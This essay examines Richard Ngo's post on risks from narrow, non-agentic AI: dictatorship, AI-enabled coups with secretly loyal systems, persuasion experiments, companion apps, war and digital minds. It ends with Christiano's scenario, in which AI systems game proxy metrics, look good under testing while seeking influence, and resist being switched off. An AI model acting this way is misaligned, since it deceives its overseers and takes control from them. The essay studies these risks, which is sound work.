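# Richard Ngo on catastrophic risks from narrow, non-agentic AI

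## What the post asks, and what "narrow" and "non-agentic" mean

"Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI" is an essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted online in January 2021. It surveys ways AI could do lasting harm to humanity without any AI system trying to take power for itself. Scenarios in which AI systems do take power had already received far more scrutiny, and Ngo wanted to know what other risks remained. He took some of them seriously, doubted others, and warned that all of it was very speculative.

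Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, dropped out of a PhD in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He resigned in November 2024, as the news site Transformer reported in *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, and has since worked as an independent researcher.

### The argument Ngo had already examined

Four months before the post, Ngo had published a long report, *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The report's subject is what Ngo calls the second species argument. Humans control the planet because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build something much more intelligent that doesn't want to obey them, they may end up as only the second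 most powerful "species" on Earth. In *AGI safety from first principles* Ngo split the argument into four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes the relevant humans don't want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

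Assuming in each case that the earlier claims hold, Ngo was most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, which is about agency. The research group AI Impacts quotes a 2024 restatement of the second species argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight". One objection that AI Impacts lists is that a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. Superhuman skill in one area isn't enough for the second species argument, which also requires breadth and goals.

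Ngo ended his 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, by warning that its argument did not cover every existential risk from AI. Even if the argument failed, people might use AI to build weapons, or AI might shift the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity or concentrate economic power. He included in this group a scenario by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Ngo wrote that hardly anyone had looked in depth at how structural changes like these could cause long-term harm, and that he would give such arguments little credence until somebody did. The 2021 post is his own first attempt to examine the question.

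Ngo still gave the remaining risks considerable weight. In a later interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he attributed roughly 50% of his worry about existential risk from AI to alignment itself, 25% to governance failures related to alignment, and 25% to plain misuse and to conflicts that major technological change might spark.

### Two separate properties

Ngo never defines "narrow" or "non-agentic" exactly in the post. He says only that he will discuss the risks that don't depend on thinking of AIs as autonomous agents with general capabilities. That class is wider than the title suggests, because it includes systems that lack only generality or only agency, while the title names only systems that lack both. Some of what Ngo discusses doesn't fit the title at all. Digital copies of human minds, for instance, would be as general and as agentic as the people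 they copied. In all the risks he discusses, the harm comes from something other than AI agents seizing control.

Here, narrow AI means a system competent only in a limited domain. Non-agentic AI means a system that does not choose actions by planning towards goals of its own in the world.

Ngo's earlier work helps clarify what "narrow" means. In 2020 he contrasted AIs that do well at a task because their developers optimised them for it with AIs that pick up new tasks by generalising from what they learned elsewhere. He compared the first kind to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. He thought of this as a spectrum, partly because the borders of a "task" are arbitrary. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero trained against itself and then played humans, who have different styles, which could count as one task or two.

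In the AXRP interview, Ngo gave three possible signs of generality: coping with many environments, learning a new task from a few examples, and acting coherently over long periods. He thought these were connected. A system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but one that faces variety, scarce data or long time spans has to do more with limited experience.

Agency also comes in degrees, along several dimensions. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ngo for AXRP, described Ngo's view as a set of sliders: self-awareness, planning, choosing actions for their consequences, sensitivity to scale, coherence and flexibility. Ngo had said in 2020 that a system counts as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of these, even if not perfectly on all. He explained sensitivity to scale with the example of getting a coffee, where people plan well but keep their goal small. Ordering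 ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people don't do it because they don't see themselves as trying to make coffee as certain as possible.

Five familiar systems show how the two properties come apart.

| System | Domain | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Looks many moves ahead, towards a goal that exists only on the board |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Practically none: a sequence of amino acids goes in and a predicted shape comes out |
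| News feed | Ranking posts | Very little: it scores posts by the reactions it predicts |
| Language model answering one question | Very broad | Little: it writes a reply and stops |
| Language model working for hours as an agent | Very broad | Considerable: it picks its next step, uses tools, checks the result and changes course |

The chess engine is hard to classify because it plans better than any human but scores close to zero on the other sliders, and its plans don't reach beyond the game. It also shows why we shouldn't guess how general a system must be from how hard its task looks. Ngo opened his case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written in 2021 for a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems much less general than people had expected.

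The two language models in the table may be the same network. They differ in the software around them, the tools they can use and how long they run. The user supplies the goal in both cases, but in the last row the system does the planning, which is enough to move it well towards the agentic end. So "non-agentic" describes how a model is used at least as much as it describes the model itself.

### The news feed and the toaster

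The row for the news feed looks uncontroversial, but Ngo and Christiano disagreed about it when they discussed the post in its comments. Ngo classed Facebook's feed as non-agentic and yet as "future-steering in a weak sense", because it pushes society towards political polarisation. He then asked whether Christiano agreed that a world with many more such feeds would be no great concern for the very long term. (Whether feeds really do polarise people is an empirical question, and neither man argued it.)

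Christiano did not accept that the feed steers anything in a meaningful sense, and said that a toaster steers the world towards toast in roughly the same way. He thought a system steers towards polarisation if it chooses its actions because they will lead to polarisation later. The feed, in his view, relies instead on what he called a random association between certain short-term events and polarisation.

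He then partly retracted this, allowing that the feed and a system that really steers the future might differ only in degree. He cared more about whether the steering grows as the technology improves, since only then could it come to rival human steering. He thought a better feed, like a better toaster, would do its job better without gaining any more influence over the future.

He thought A/B testing came much closer. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users and keeps the version that scores better on a chosen measure. If a company compared effects across whole populations and over years, instead of treating each user separately for a week, it would keep whatever raised the measure in the long run, even if it worked in ways no engineer had thought of. This would steer the future towards higher scores on that measure. Christiano added that even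 this could reach the very long term only with some generalisation, since nobody can run a test for a century and then act on the result.

Much of this dispute is about the definition of a word, on which Christiano said he had no real view. But it suggests a practical test, which is whether the system would behave differently if the distant consequence were different. Ngo used almost the same test in 2020, when he explained that an agent is sensitive to scale if differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what it does now. If engagement began to make people more moderate, the feed would still rank posts exactly as before, but it would now "steer" towards harmony. By Ngo's criterion, then, the feed is not sensitive to scale. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about steering, while Ngo is right that the feed is not an agent.

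Other systems would score slightly higher. A feed trained on whether users were still around a year later would respond to a somewhat more distant outcome. The scaled-up A/B programme would respond to a good deal more, even though neither version being compared has a goal, because the company repeatedly tests versions and selects which to keep. Someone who inspected only the ranking software would correctly call it non-agentic but would miss that the company's selection process was steering it.

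### Where the category stands in 2026

When Ngo wrote the post, GPT-3 was the leading example of a system that generalised across language tasks, and it mostly produced one piece of text at a time. The strongest models of 2026 are general, and people often use them as agents, so they are further than GPT-3 was from the narrow, non-agentic AI in his title. Ngo expected something like this. He told AXRP that he foresaw systems that would beat humans at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, then an hour, then possibly a day, before any could handle the strategically vital tasks that take six months or a year.

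Narrow tools still rank posts, filter spam and predict the shapes of proteins, though, and some people think the danger from them is underrated. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* concedes that losing control to AI depends on AGI but argues that many other serious risks do not. A malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities. This argument is about what would be enough for a disaster, so it holds whether or not general models can give the same help.

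Non-agency has also become a design goal. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. A world model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would answer questions using those theories. Both would explicitly track their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up research and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. It would be very general, so the proposal works only if a highly capable system can be general without being an agent.

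That is open to doubt, because someone could ask such a system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again, and the loop as a whole would be an agent. Ngo also shares, in part, a deeper worry with Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could threaten human existence. Even an obedient AI has to work out intermediate steps towards whatever it has been told to do, and Ngo regards this ability as close to the core of general intelligence. He agrees that as it grows, it becomes less and less natural for a system to make an exception for humans and never treat them as means. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how tightly these traits go together in systems only somewhat better than people, where he expects reality to be messier.

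### Two versions and four questions

The post exists in two versions. The Alignment Forum version opens with five concerns about advanced AI, including the second species argument, which Ngo sets aside. Its longest section criticises Christiano's scenario, in which the pursuit of easily measured goals gradually displaces human intentions. Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. Ngo added a note that he no longer fully endorsed the section and left it up for reference. He removed the section from the Effective Altruism Forum version, which therefore lists four concerns, and directed readers to the Alignment Forum version for the debate.

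The conclusion is the same in both. Christiano's scenario has no place of its own in it, so the correction cost Ngo an argument but none of his closing questions. He was leaning, he wrote, towards thinking about the risks from advanced narrow, non-agentic AI mainly by asking:

1. What raises the chance of global totalitarianism?
2. What raises the chance of conflict between great powers?
3. What makes the misuse of AI likelier, or more harmful?
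4. In what ways might digital emulations of people, or AIs that matter morally, be vulnerable?

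## The risks Ngo identified: permanent dictatorship, manipulation, war and mistreated digital minds

Ngo's worry about totalitarianism starts from inequality. Some groups might permanently lose their say in society, which would lock in the values of whoever remained in charge. He didn't think inequality alone would cause this, but he thought AI might, by letting a very small group rule without needing anyone else. He put no probability on any risk in the post, so we can judge how seriously he took each one only from his wording.

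### From inequality to dictatorship

Ngo observes that the treatment of slaves, women, non-Europeans and animals has improved over the last few centuries, though all of them started with little power. He mostly credits the moral concerns of existing elites, backed by public opinion in wealthy countries. He gives less weight to the bargaining power of the oppressed, because reformers often made large sacrifices, as when Britain paid heavily to end the slave trade and the United States fought the Civil War. He thinks anti-colonial movements may be an exception, but that moral pressure, such as public opposition to harming peaceful protesters, mattered there too.

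A sharp rise in inequality could make that pressure less effective. Most people today can earn income from their skills, which limits how unequal a society becomes. The industrial revolution automated much physical labour, but intellectual skills then became more valuable. Horses had no such skills and lost almost all their economic value. Ngo thought AI could do to people roughly what engines did to horses, except that social skills would keep their value because people care about human contact for its own sake.

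Even so, he thought society could survive much greater inequality. The world would also be much richer, and as long as the poor kept about as much political power as they have now, they could push the rich to share. He worried more about a group whose AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival could overcome. The more such a group relied on AI to keep control, the fewer people it would need, down to a single immortal dictator ruling the world. A ruler nobody can overthrow can also behave worse than most dictators do, and Ngo's example is North Korea.

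The historical premise is open to dispute. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public education and healthcare to stave off the political upheaval and threat of socialist revolution that came with industrialisation. Ngo plays down this kind of bargaining power. The inclusion of animals in his own list also weakens his case, because they have no bargaining power and later in the post he uses factory farming as his model of exploitation on an industrial scale. His account therefore fits abolition better than it fits the welfare state. If workers won some of their rights by being able to threaten elites, automation could weaken those rights along with their wages.

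Ngo next treats economic and political inequality as separable, although he says the first makes it easier to subvert politics. Carvalho describes one way this could happen. If advanced AI stays expensive and hard to copy, a few companies could absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They could then punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off the AI it depended on. Carvalho calls his wider scenario a tail risk, and this part of it depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply. Even then, the result would be an oligarchy, which falls short of permanent rule by one group.

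### Coups and slower routes to power

Ngo said little about how the small group would get power in the first place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, fill that gap. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people, including soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state. AI that surpassed the top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could remove this dependence in three ways:

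- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that were loyal only to them.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appeared to serve an institution but really served one person.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most powerful systems to themselves until they were strong enough to act.

They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in established democracies. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson says plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The AI in these scenarios does the jobs of soldiers and officials, so it is neither narrow nor non-agentic, but the people using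 it are the ones who seize power.

Rose Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that money is hard to turn into labour today because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate in very large organisations. A company with enough computing power could copy its AI workers, so the rich could get far more done and become richer. In her American example, elections continue, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, voters back whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

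Hadshar's story directly challenges Ngo's view that inequality is survivable, because the poor in it keep their votes and get richer but still lose control of the decisions that matter.

Almost everyone would lose from this, including many of today's elites, so one objection is that they should be able to stop it. Hadshar gave Qureshi four reasons they might not: change may outpace institutions, people may not notice in time, war or unemployment may distract them, and high returns on capital may buy off many who could resist. She also said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stopped at its current level.

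There is less evidence about whether such rule would last. When Qureshi raised the fall of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, Hadshar replied that rivals had conquered the first and outcompeted the second. A single world power would have no rivals. Several powers might also agree to divide the world and have AI enforce the deal in perpetuity, though she doesn't know whether that will be technically possible. Ngo's immortal dictator would also never face a struggle over succession.

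Ngo expected the most effective protection to come from applying existing approaches, such as laws against mass surveillance, to AI. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to be audited for secret loyalties, several institutions to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. One drawback is that audits would also prevent secret loyalties planted with good intentions. Hadshar gives the example of a company that plants one so that it can switch its systems off if a government tries to seize power with them.

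### Manipulation

Ngo gave three reasons why manipulating people might suit narrow AI. Training data is plentiful because many humans can give detailed feedback. The task is fairly isolated, since changing one person's mind depends little on the rest of the world. The data also stays useful because human psychology is fairly stable. He thought that even an AI that couldn't out-argue people in general might be very good at emotional manipulation, especially of people who were off guard.

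Ngo divided the risk of manipulation into two kinds. "AI propaganda" is the large-scale use of weaker techniques, for example by political campaigns. "Mind-hacking" is the use of stronger techniques on chosen targets, for example by an interest group to persuade or coerce a politician.

Ngo expected defences against mind-hacking to come faster than defences against propaganda, because its most valuable targets are elites, who would act promptly once convincing demonstrations overcame initial scepticism. Tools for distinguishing AI avatars from real people on video would probably lag behind the avatars, but a mind-hacking system has to behave unusually at some point, and software could flag that. Protection might eventually be as common as spam filters, though perhaps less effective. Propaganda is harder to ban, and its audience is less informed and less careful. He thought its main effect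 would be to make totalitarian takeovers more likely, by stirring up emotion and polarisation that could justify extreme actions.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) had covered some of the same ground two months earlier, and Ngo gave feedback on a draft. The tools he discusses include software that analyses audiences, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise one person on how to win over another. He expected gradual progress and a modest decline in society's ability to work out what is true. Even that worried him, because it would make society worse at solving all its other problems. He also expected ideological movements to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. The richest movements would have the best tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies.

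One reader suggested that the number of ideologies could stay the same while each became "stickier", and Kokotajlo accepted that he might have been wrong to emphasise the number. The same reader questioned the subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", because the post was mostly about persuasion helping some humans gain power over others. Kokotajlo agreed that the wording was a mistake, but still thought it could count as an odd kind of AI takeover if an ideology that had used AI to entrench itself conquered the world.

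### What the persuasion experiments found

Large experiments now support Ngo's point about training data. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group.

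The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The chatbot then sent the reply that this model rated highest out of at least 12 candidates. This method added about 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. It raised one small model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Narrow training for persuasion therefore works even without the largest models.

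Ngo seems to have been wrong about the technique, at least for changing opinions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points, which gives little support to fears that AI will find each person's weak spot. This doesn't rule out mind-hacking, since none of these experiments involved months of studying one politician. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the claims made in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more convincing.

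AI can also now out-argue people, though Ngo had been willing to assume it couldn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, so it seems to come from the number of claims the AI can make. When debaters were given a tool to practise against the AI and study what it would have said, they improved by one point, which was not statistically significant. This fits Ngo's guess that an AI that teaches humans to persuade would be less powerful than one that does the persuading.

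In recent experiments, chatbots changed voters' views on a policy more than their support for candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review the experiments, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It raised support for its candidate by 2–3 points out of 100. The effect reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

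In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue worked worst, adding 16.2 points, while a mixture that included emotional appeals and requests for commitment added 23.7. Most of the effect came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Ngo's emphasis on emotion may therefore apply better to getting people to act than to changing their opinions.

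The effects on opinion fade, but not completely. About a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

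These results fall well short of showing the damage to collective judgement that Ngo and Kokotajlo feared. The experiments paid people for their attention, which no campaign can count on getting. Rival campaigns might also cancel each other out. Someone who changes their mind after learning a true and relevant fact is better informed, so the same nine-point shift could mean better or worse judgement depending on what caused it. The evidence about accuracy is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied. If audiences can't filter out falsehoods, they depend heavily on the companies that build the models. Those companies could also decide what positions their models will argue for, which would give them some of the concentrated power Ngo worried about.

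Simple defences against AI persuasion have had mixed results. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

### Addiction and AI companions

Ngo was less worried about addiction. He argued that plenty of people avoid heroin because they know what it does. If AI became as addictive, he expected similar knowledge to spread, along with tools such as website blockers, although AI is much easier to start using. He called the likely result a large public health problem, "but not a catastrophic threat". He was unsure whether it would be bad for AI friends and partners to replace human ones, but more confident that they would give manipulators another way to influence people.

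Controlled trials of companion chatbots have so far had less alarming results than the comparison with heroin would imply. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot at a four-week follow-up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking AI was gratifying at first but lost some appeal with repeated use.

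But averages may hide harm to some users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, covering more than 300,000 messages. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes mixed results from a longitudinal trial of extended chatbot use. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and emotional reliance, while other users got some short-term relief. Causation could run in either direction, since lonely people may chat more.

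*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps tried to keep users from leaving by responding to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, which increased engagement. Transformer suggests that the extreme sycophancy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, may have played a significant role in several suicides. These harms are serious, but they fit Ngo's description of a public health problem.

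### Fragile services, war and weapons

Ngo discussed manipulation as part of a wider concern based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's idea is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states became much better at policing individuals and governing globally. That remedy is in tension with Ngo's first risk, because a would-be world dictator would want the same powers.

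If a single AI system ran the internet or the electrical grid, one bug or virus could cause a global catastrophe. Ngo thought this risk was predictable enough for ordinary mechanisms to handle, especially as people already distrust AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about deliberate attacks, such as using narrow AI to manipulate stock markets. They cited the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and a second crash in August 2015, which rules introduced after the first had failed to prevent. This is a fair objection to relying on regulators to get it right first time, but neither crash came close to a global catastrophe, so Ngo's broader judgement still holds.

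He was more concerned about war between great powers. He followed Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who argue that a technology can cause harm without an accident or a malicious user, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They call this structural risk. For example, a state that breaks into a rival's networks to learn about threats may appear to be preparing an attack. AI might also help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear forces. The rival could then no longer be sure it could strike back, and in a crisis both sides would have more reason to strike first. Ngo called great-power conflict the most pressing structural possibility but said he had little to add to the existing work.

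In Ngo's view, nuclear weapons are fortunately easy enough to build that rivals can deter each other, but hard enough that most countries don't have them. New weapons could upset this balance, and a weapon many times more powerful would make stopping proliferation correspondingly more important. Narrow AI could also make existing kinds of attack easier. According to Transformer, narrow systems would be enough to carry out damaging cyber attacks at scale or help non-experts build a dirty bomb.

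### Digital minds

The last risk Ngo identified is harm to AIs themselves. He expected people eventually to build AIs that can suffer and whose interests matter morally. If these were more useful than other AIs, companies might exploit them in huge numbers, much as factory farms do with animals. He admitted that this argument rests on confusing premises. Nobody knows how to tell which AIs are conscious, or what pleasure and pain would mean for a mind very unlike ours.

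Ngo found it easier to reason about emulations, digital copies of human minds, because they would at first differ only slightly from people. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which competition gradually strips emulations of many traits we value, and they end up dominating the world. Ngo doubted the details but accepted the underlying point. Human values change slowly partly because nobody can edit a person or make a thousand copies of the most productive person, but both would be possible with emulations.

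Legal rights would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Anyone with suitable hardware could create or delete an emulation, so protecting emulations would probably require closely monitoring all such hardware. But whoever controlled the hardware would control every mind running on it. If most people were emulations, a computer virus could threaten humanity's existence.

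## Would optimising for measurable goals cost humans control? Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

The scenario Ngo criticised comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano's essay about what might happen if people deploy powerful AI widely without solving alignment. Christiano doubted that a single AI system would suddenly overpower everyone, and instead described a slower failure in two parts.

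### Christiano's two-part story

Part I is about easily measured goals, meaning those where people can check success quickly and with little effort. For example, if you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many approaches and keep whichever works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find something that wins his vote. Trial and error won't work if you want to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly check whether you succeeded.

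It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap in difficulty because it can search through a huge number of strategies. Christiano expected people to give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The AI might do this at first by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding the force's failures and coercing people who complain.

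People would correct the proxies for a while. Then correcting them would become too complex for human reasoning, and millions of systems pursuing simple goals would resist large reforms. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since they would be getting richer and the indicators would look good. Human values would end up as one weak influence on the future among many. Christiano called this a slow-rolling catastrophe, or "going out with a whimper".

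Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because good performance is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is more specific. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

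If influence-seekers did emerge, testing for good behaviour would encourage them to look good. They would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, which Christiano called "going out with a bang". Humans could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that it is ignored.

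### Ngo's two default expectations

Ngo thought such exceptional claims needed exceptional evidence. The public case for Part I consisted of half a blog post and one follow-up, Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), yet Ngo knew of a number of people who found it compelling.

A survey that Clarke and two colleagues ran in August 2020 and published in 2021 suggests he was right about its popularity. They sent it to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and got 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents gave 18% to Part I, 16% to Part II and 16% to a single hostile superintelligence. War and misuse together got 26%, and other causes got 25%. Individuals disagreed sharply, with at least one person giving 70% or more to each scenario. The median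 respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The results show how unsettled the field was, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

Ngo countered Christiano's scenario with two default expectations. One is that useful technologies usually do much more good than harm. Google optimises its search engine mainly for easily measured goals, but people have far better access to information than before. Ngo expected narrow AI to help people steer the future similarly, for example through better translation, education and scientific research.

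Christiano didn't dispute this, but he was concerned about relative influence. Human reasoning is now almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future, and it will have to share that role with automated reasoning, which will also benefit from the new tools. Ngo replied that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano answered that automated reasoning, unlike muscle power, might favour some long-term goals over others. If it does, people could be much better off than today and still lose their say over the future.

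Ngo's other default is that people stop uses of technology that plainly harm them. He called this less reliable, since many harmful uses continue, but thought an unprecedented catastrophe should produce unprecedented support for stopping it.

Clarke had already listed five reasons why people might fail to act in time:

- **Competition.** Companies and governments that refuse to use the systems fall behind those that use them.
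- **Regulatory capture.** The people who profit lobby against restrictions.
- **Ambiguity.** Critics have only a vague sense that life could be better, while the measured results keep improving.
- **Dependency.** If AI replaces most doctors and lawyers, societies may close the schools that train human ones.
- **Opposition.** The AI systems resist, because switching them off would worsen the numbers they pursue.

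The British colonisation of New Zealand was Clarke's closest historical parallel. Each Māori tribe had reason to trade land for guns and tools, since rivals devastated tribes without guns, but the tribes collectively lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of it for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Clarke thought such precedents were far from decisive and suggested looking for cases in which the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. Without those, it is hard to know how often societies escape. Still, the precedents weaken Ngo's second default, which works only if people can recognise the harm and agree on a response while they still have the power to act.

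### The dilemma about capable systems

Ngo broke Part I into four premises. The first is that the harms Christiano describes are plausible. Ngo accepted that AI could manipulate people, but thought that many of the examples needed far more than that. He questioned how a company would train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later, and how a police AI would stop independent surveys from revealing the true amount of crime. People would be actively trying to expose the police AI, so it would have to anticipate them and account for many things that are hard to measure.

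Ngo therefore argued that a narrow system trained on simple metrics couldn't cheat society on such a scale. A system general enough to do it would also be general enough to learn vague goals, just as people can follow loosely worded instructions after very few examples, so it was unclear why it would still try to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime. Christiano could answer that the system would learn the wrong goal first and then deceive its makers or resist correction. But Ngo said this would be the familiar worry about misaligned agents, and Part I would add no separate risk.

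But Christiano hadn't limited Part I to narrow or non-agentic systems, and he told Ngo that the systems in Part I understand the world as well as those in Part II do. By "trial and error" he meant how people choose among AI systems whose workings they don't understand, not how the systems reason. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"* explains that many readers, including Ngo, had misread Part I, and that both parts are versions of the second species argument. The parts differ in what the systems learn to pursue, which is high scores in Part I and influence in Part II.

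The first half of Ngo's dilemma therefore doesn't apply to Christiano's argument. The last step partly succeeds, since Christiano said he didn't really know whether his concern was distinct from the second species argument, but that affects only how to classify the risk, not how large it is. Their real disagreement was over the middle step, because a system that *can* learn a vague goal won't necessarily adopt it.

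People already game crime figures without AI. Clarke cites CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and which influences officers' promotion and pay. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. If those figures are right, the proxy became badly misleading even though crime had fallen a lot. This gaming became public, but Clarke worried that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch.

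### Competition, rival states and complexity

The second premise is that AI will amplify existing pressure towards easily measured goals. Ngo thought this pressure was weak. Voters barely scrutinise laws, so politicians don't have to optimise them ruthlessly for re-election. The biggest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments can punish companies that cause serious harm. He expected races to the bottom in a few areas, such as addictive news feeds, but thought the economy depends mainly on innovation, which is hard to measure.

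Christiano said that even without fiercer competition, organisations pursuing measurable goals would gain resources if those goals became easier to achieve relative to others. Ngo objected that this holds only where success depends on people watching metrics, and that a company maximising revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one aiming for sustainable growth. Christiano answered that long-term survival is also easy to measure, and that companies can work towards it through shorter-term targets.

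That is a good answer to the bankruptcy example, but it is incomplete. A company that survives by selling people things they are glad to have bought isn't taking control from anyone. Christiano also has to show that the profitable strategies differ from the beneficial ones in ways that customers and regulators can't fix.

The third premise is that states which hold back will fall behind economically and militarily. Ngo was unsure about this, partly because the United States didn't seem to him very worried about falling behind China. Christiano replied that the American defence establishment was very worried. Ngo's better argument, which Christiano didn't answer, was that even in a new cold war, military advantage would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies and wouldn't require a state to hand over its whole society to AI. A government trying to maximise growth might also supervise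 companies more closely.

The fourth premise is that the system eventually becomes too complex to correct. Ngo pointed out that an automated economy would in some ways be easier to understand than ours, because planners could track and analyse far more of it. He also doubted that millions of systems with different goals would all push in the same direction, and expected their efforts to mostly cancel out. Clarke's point about opposition partly answers this doubt. A policing system and a marketing system may have nothing else in common, but each would do worse on its own measure if people switched it off.

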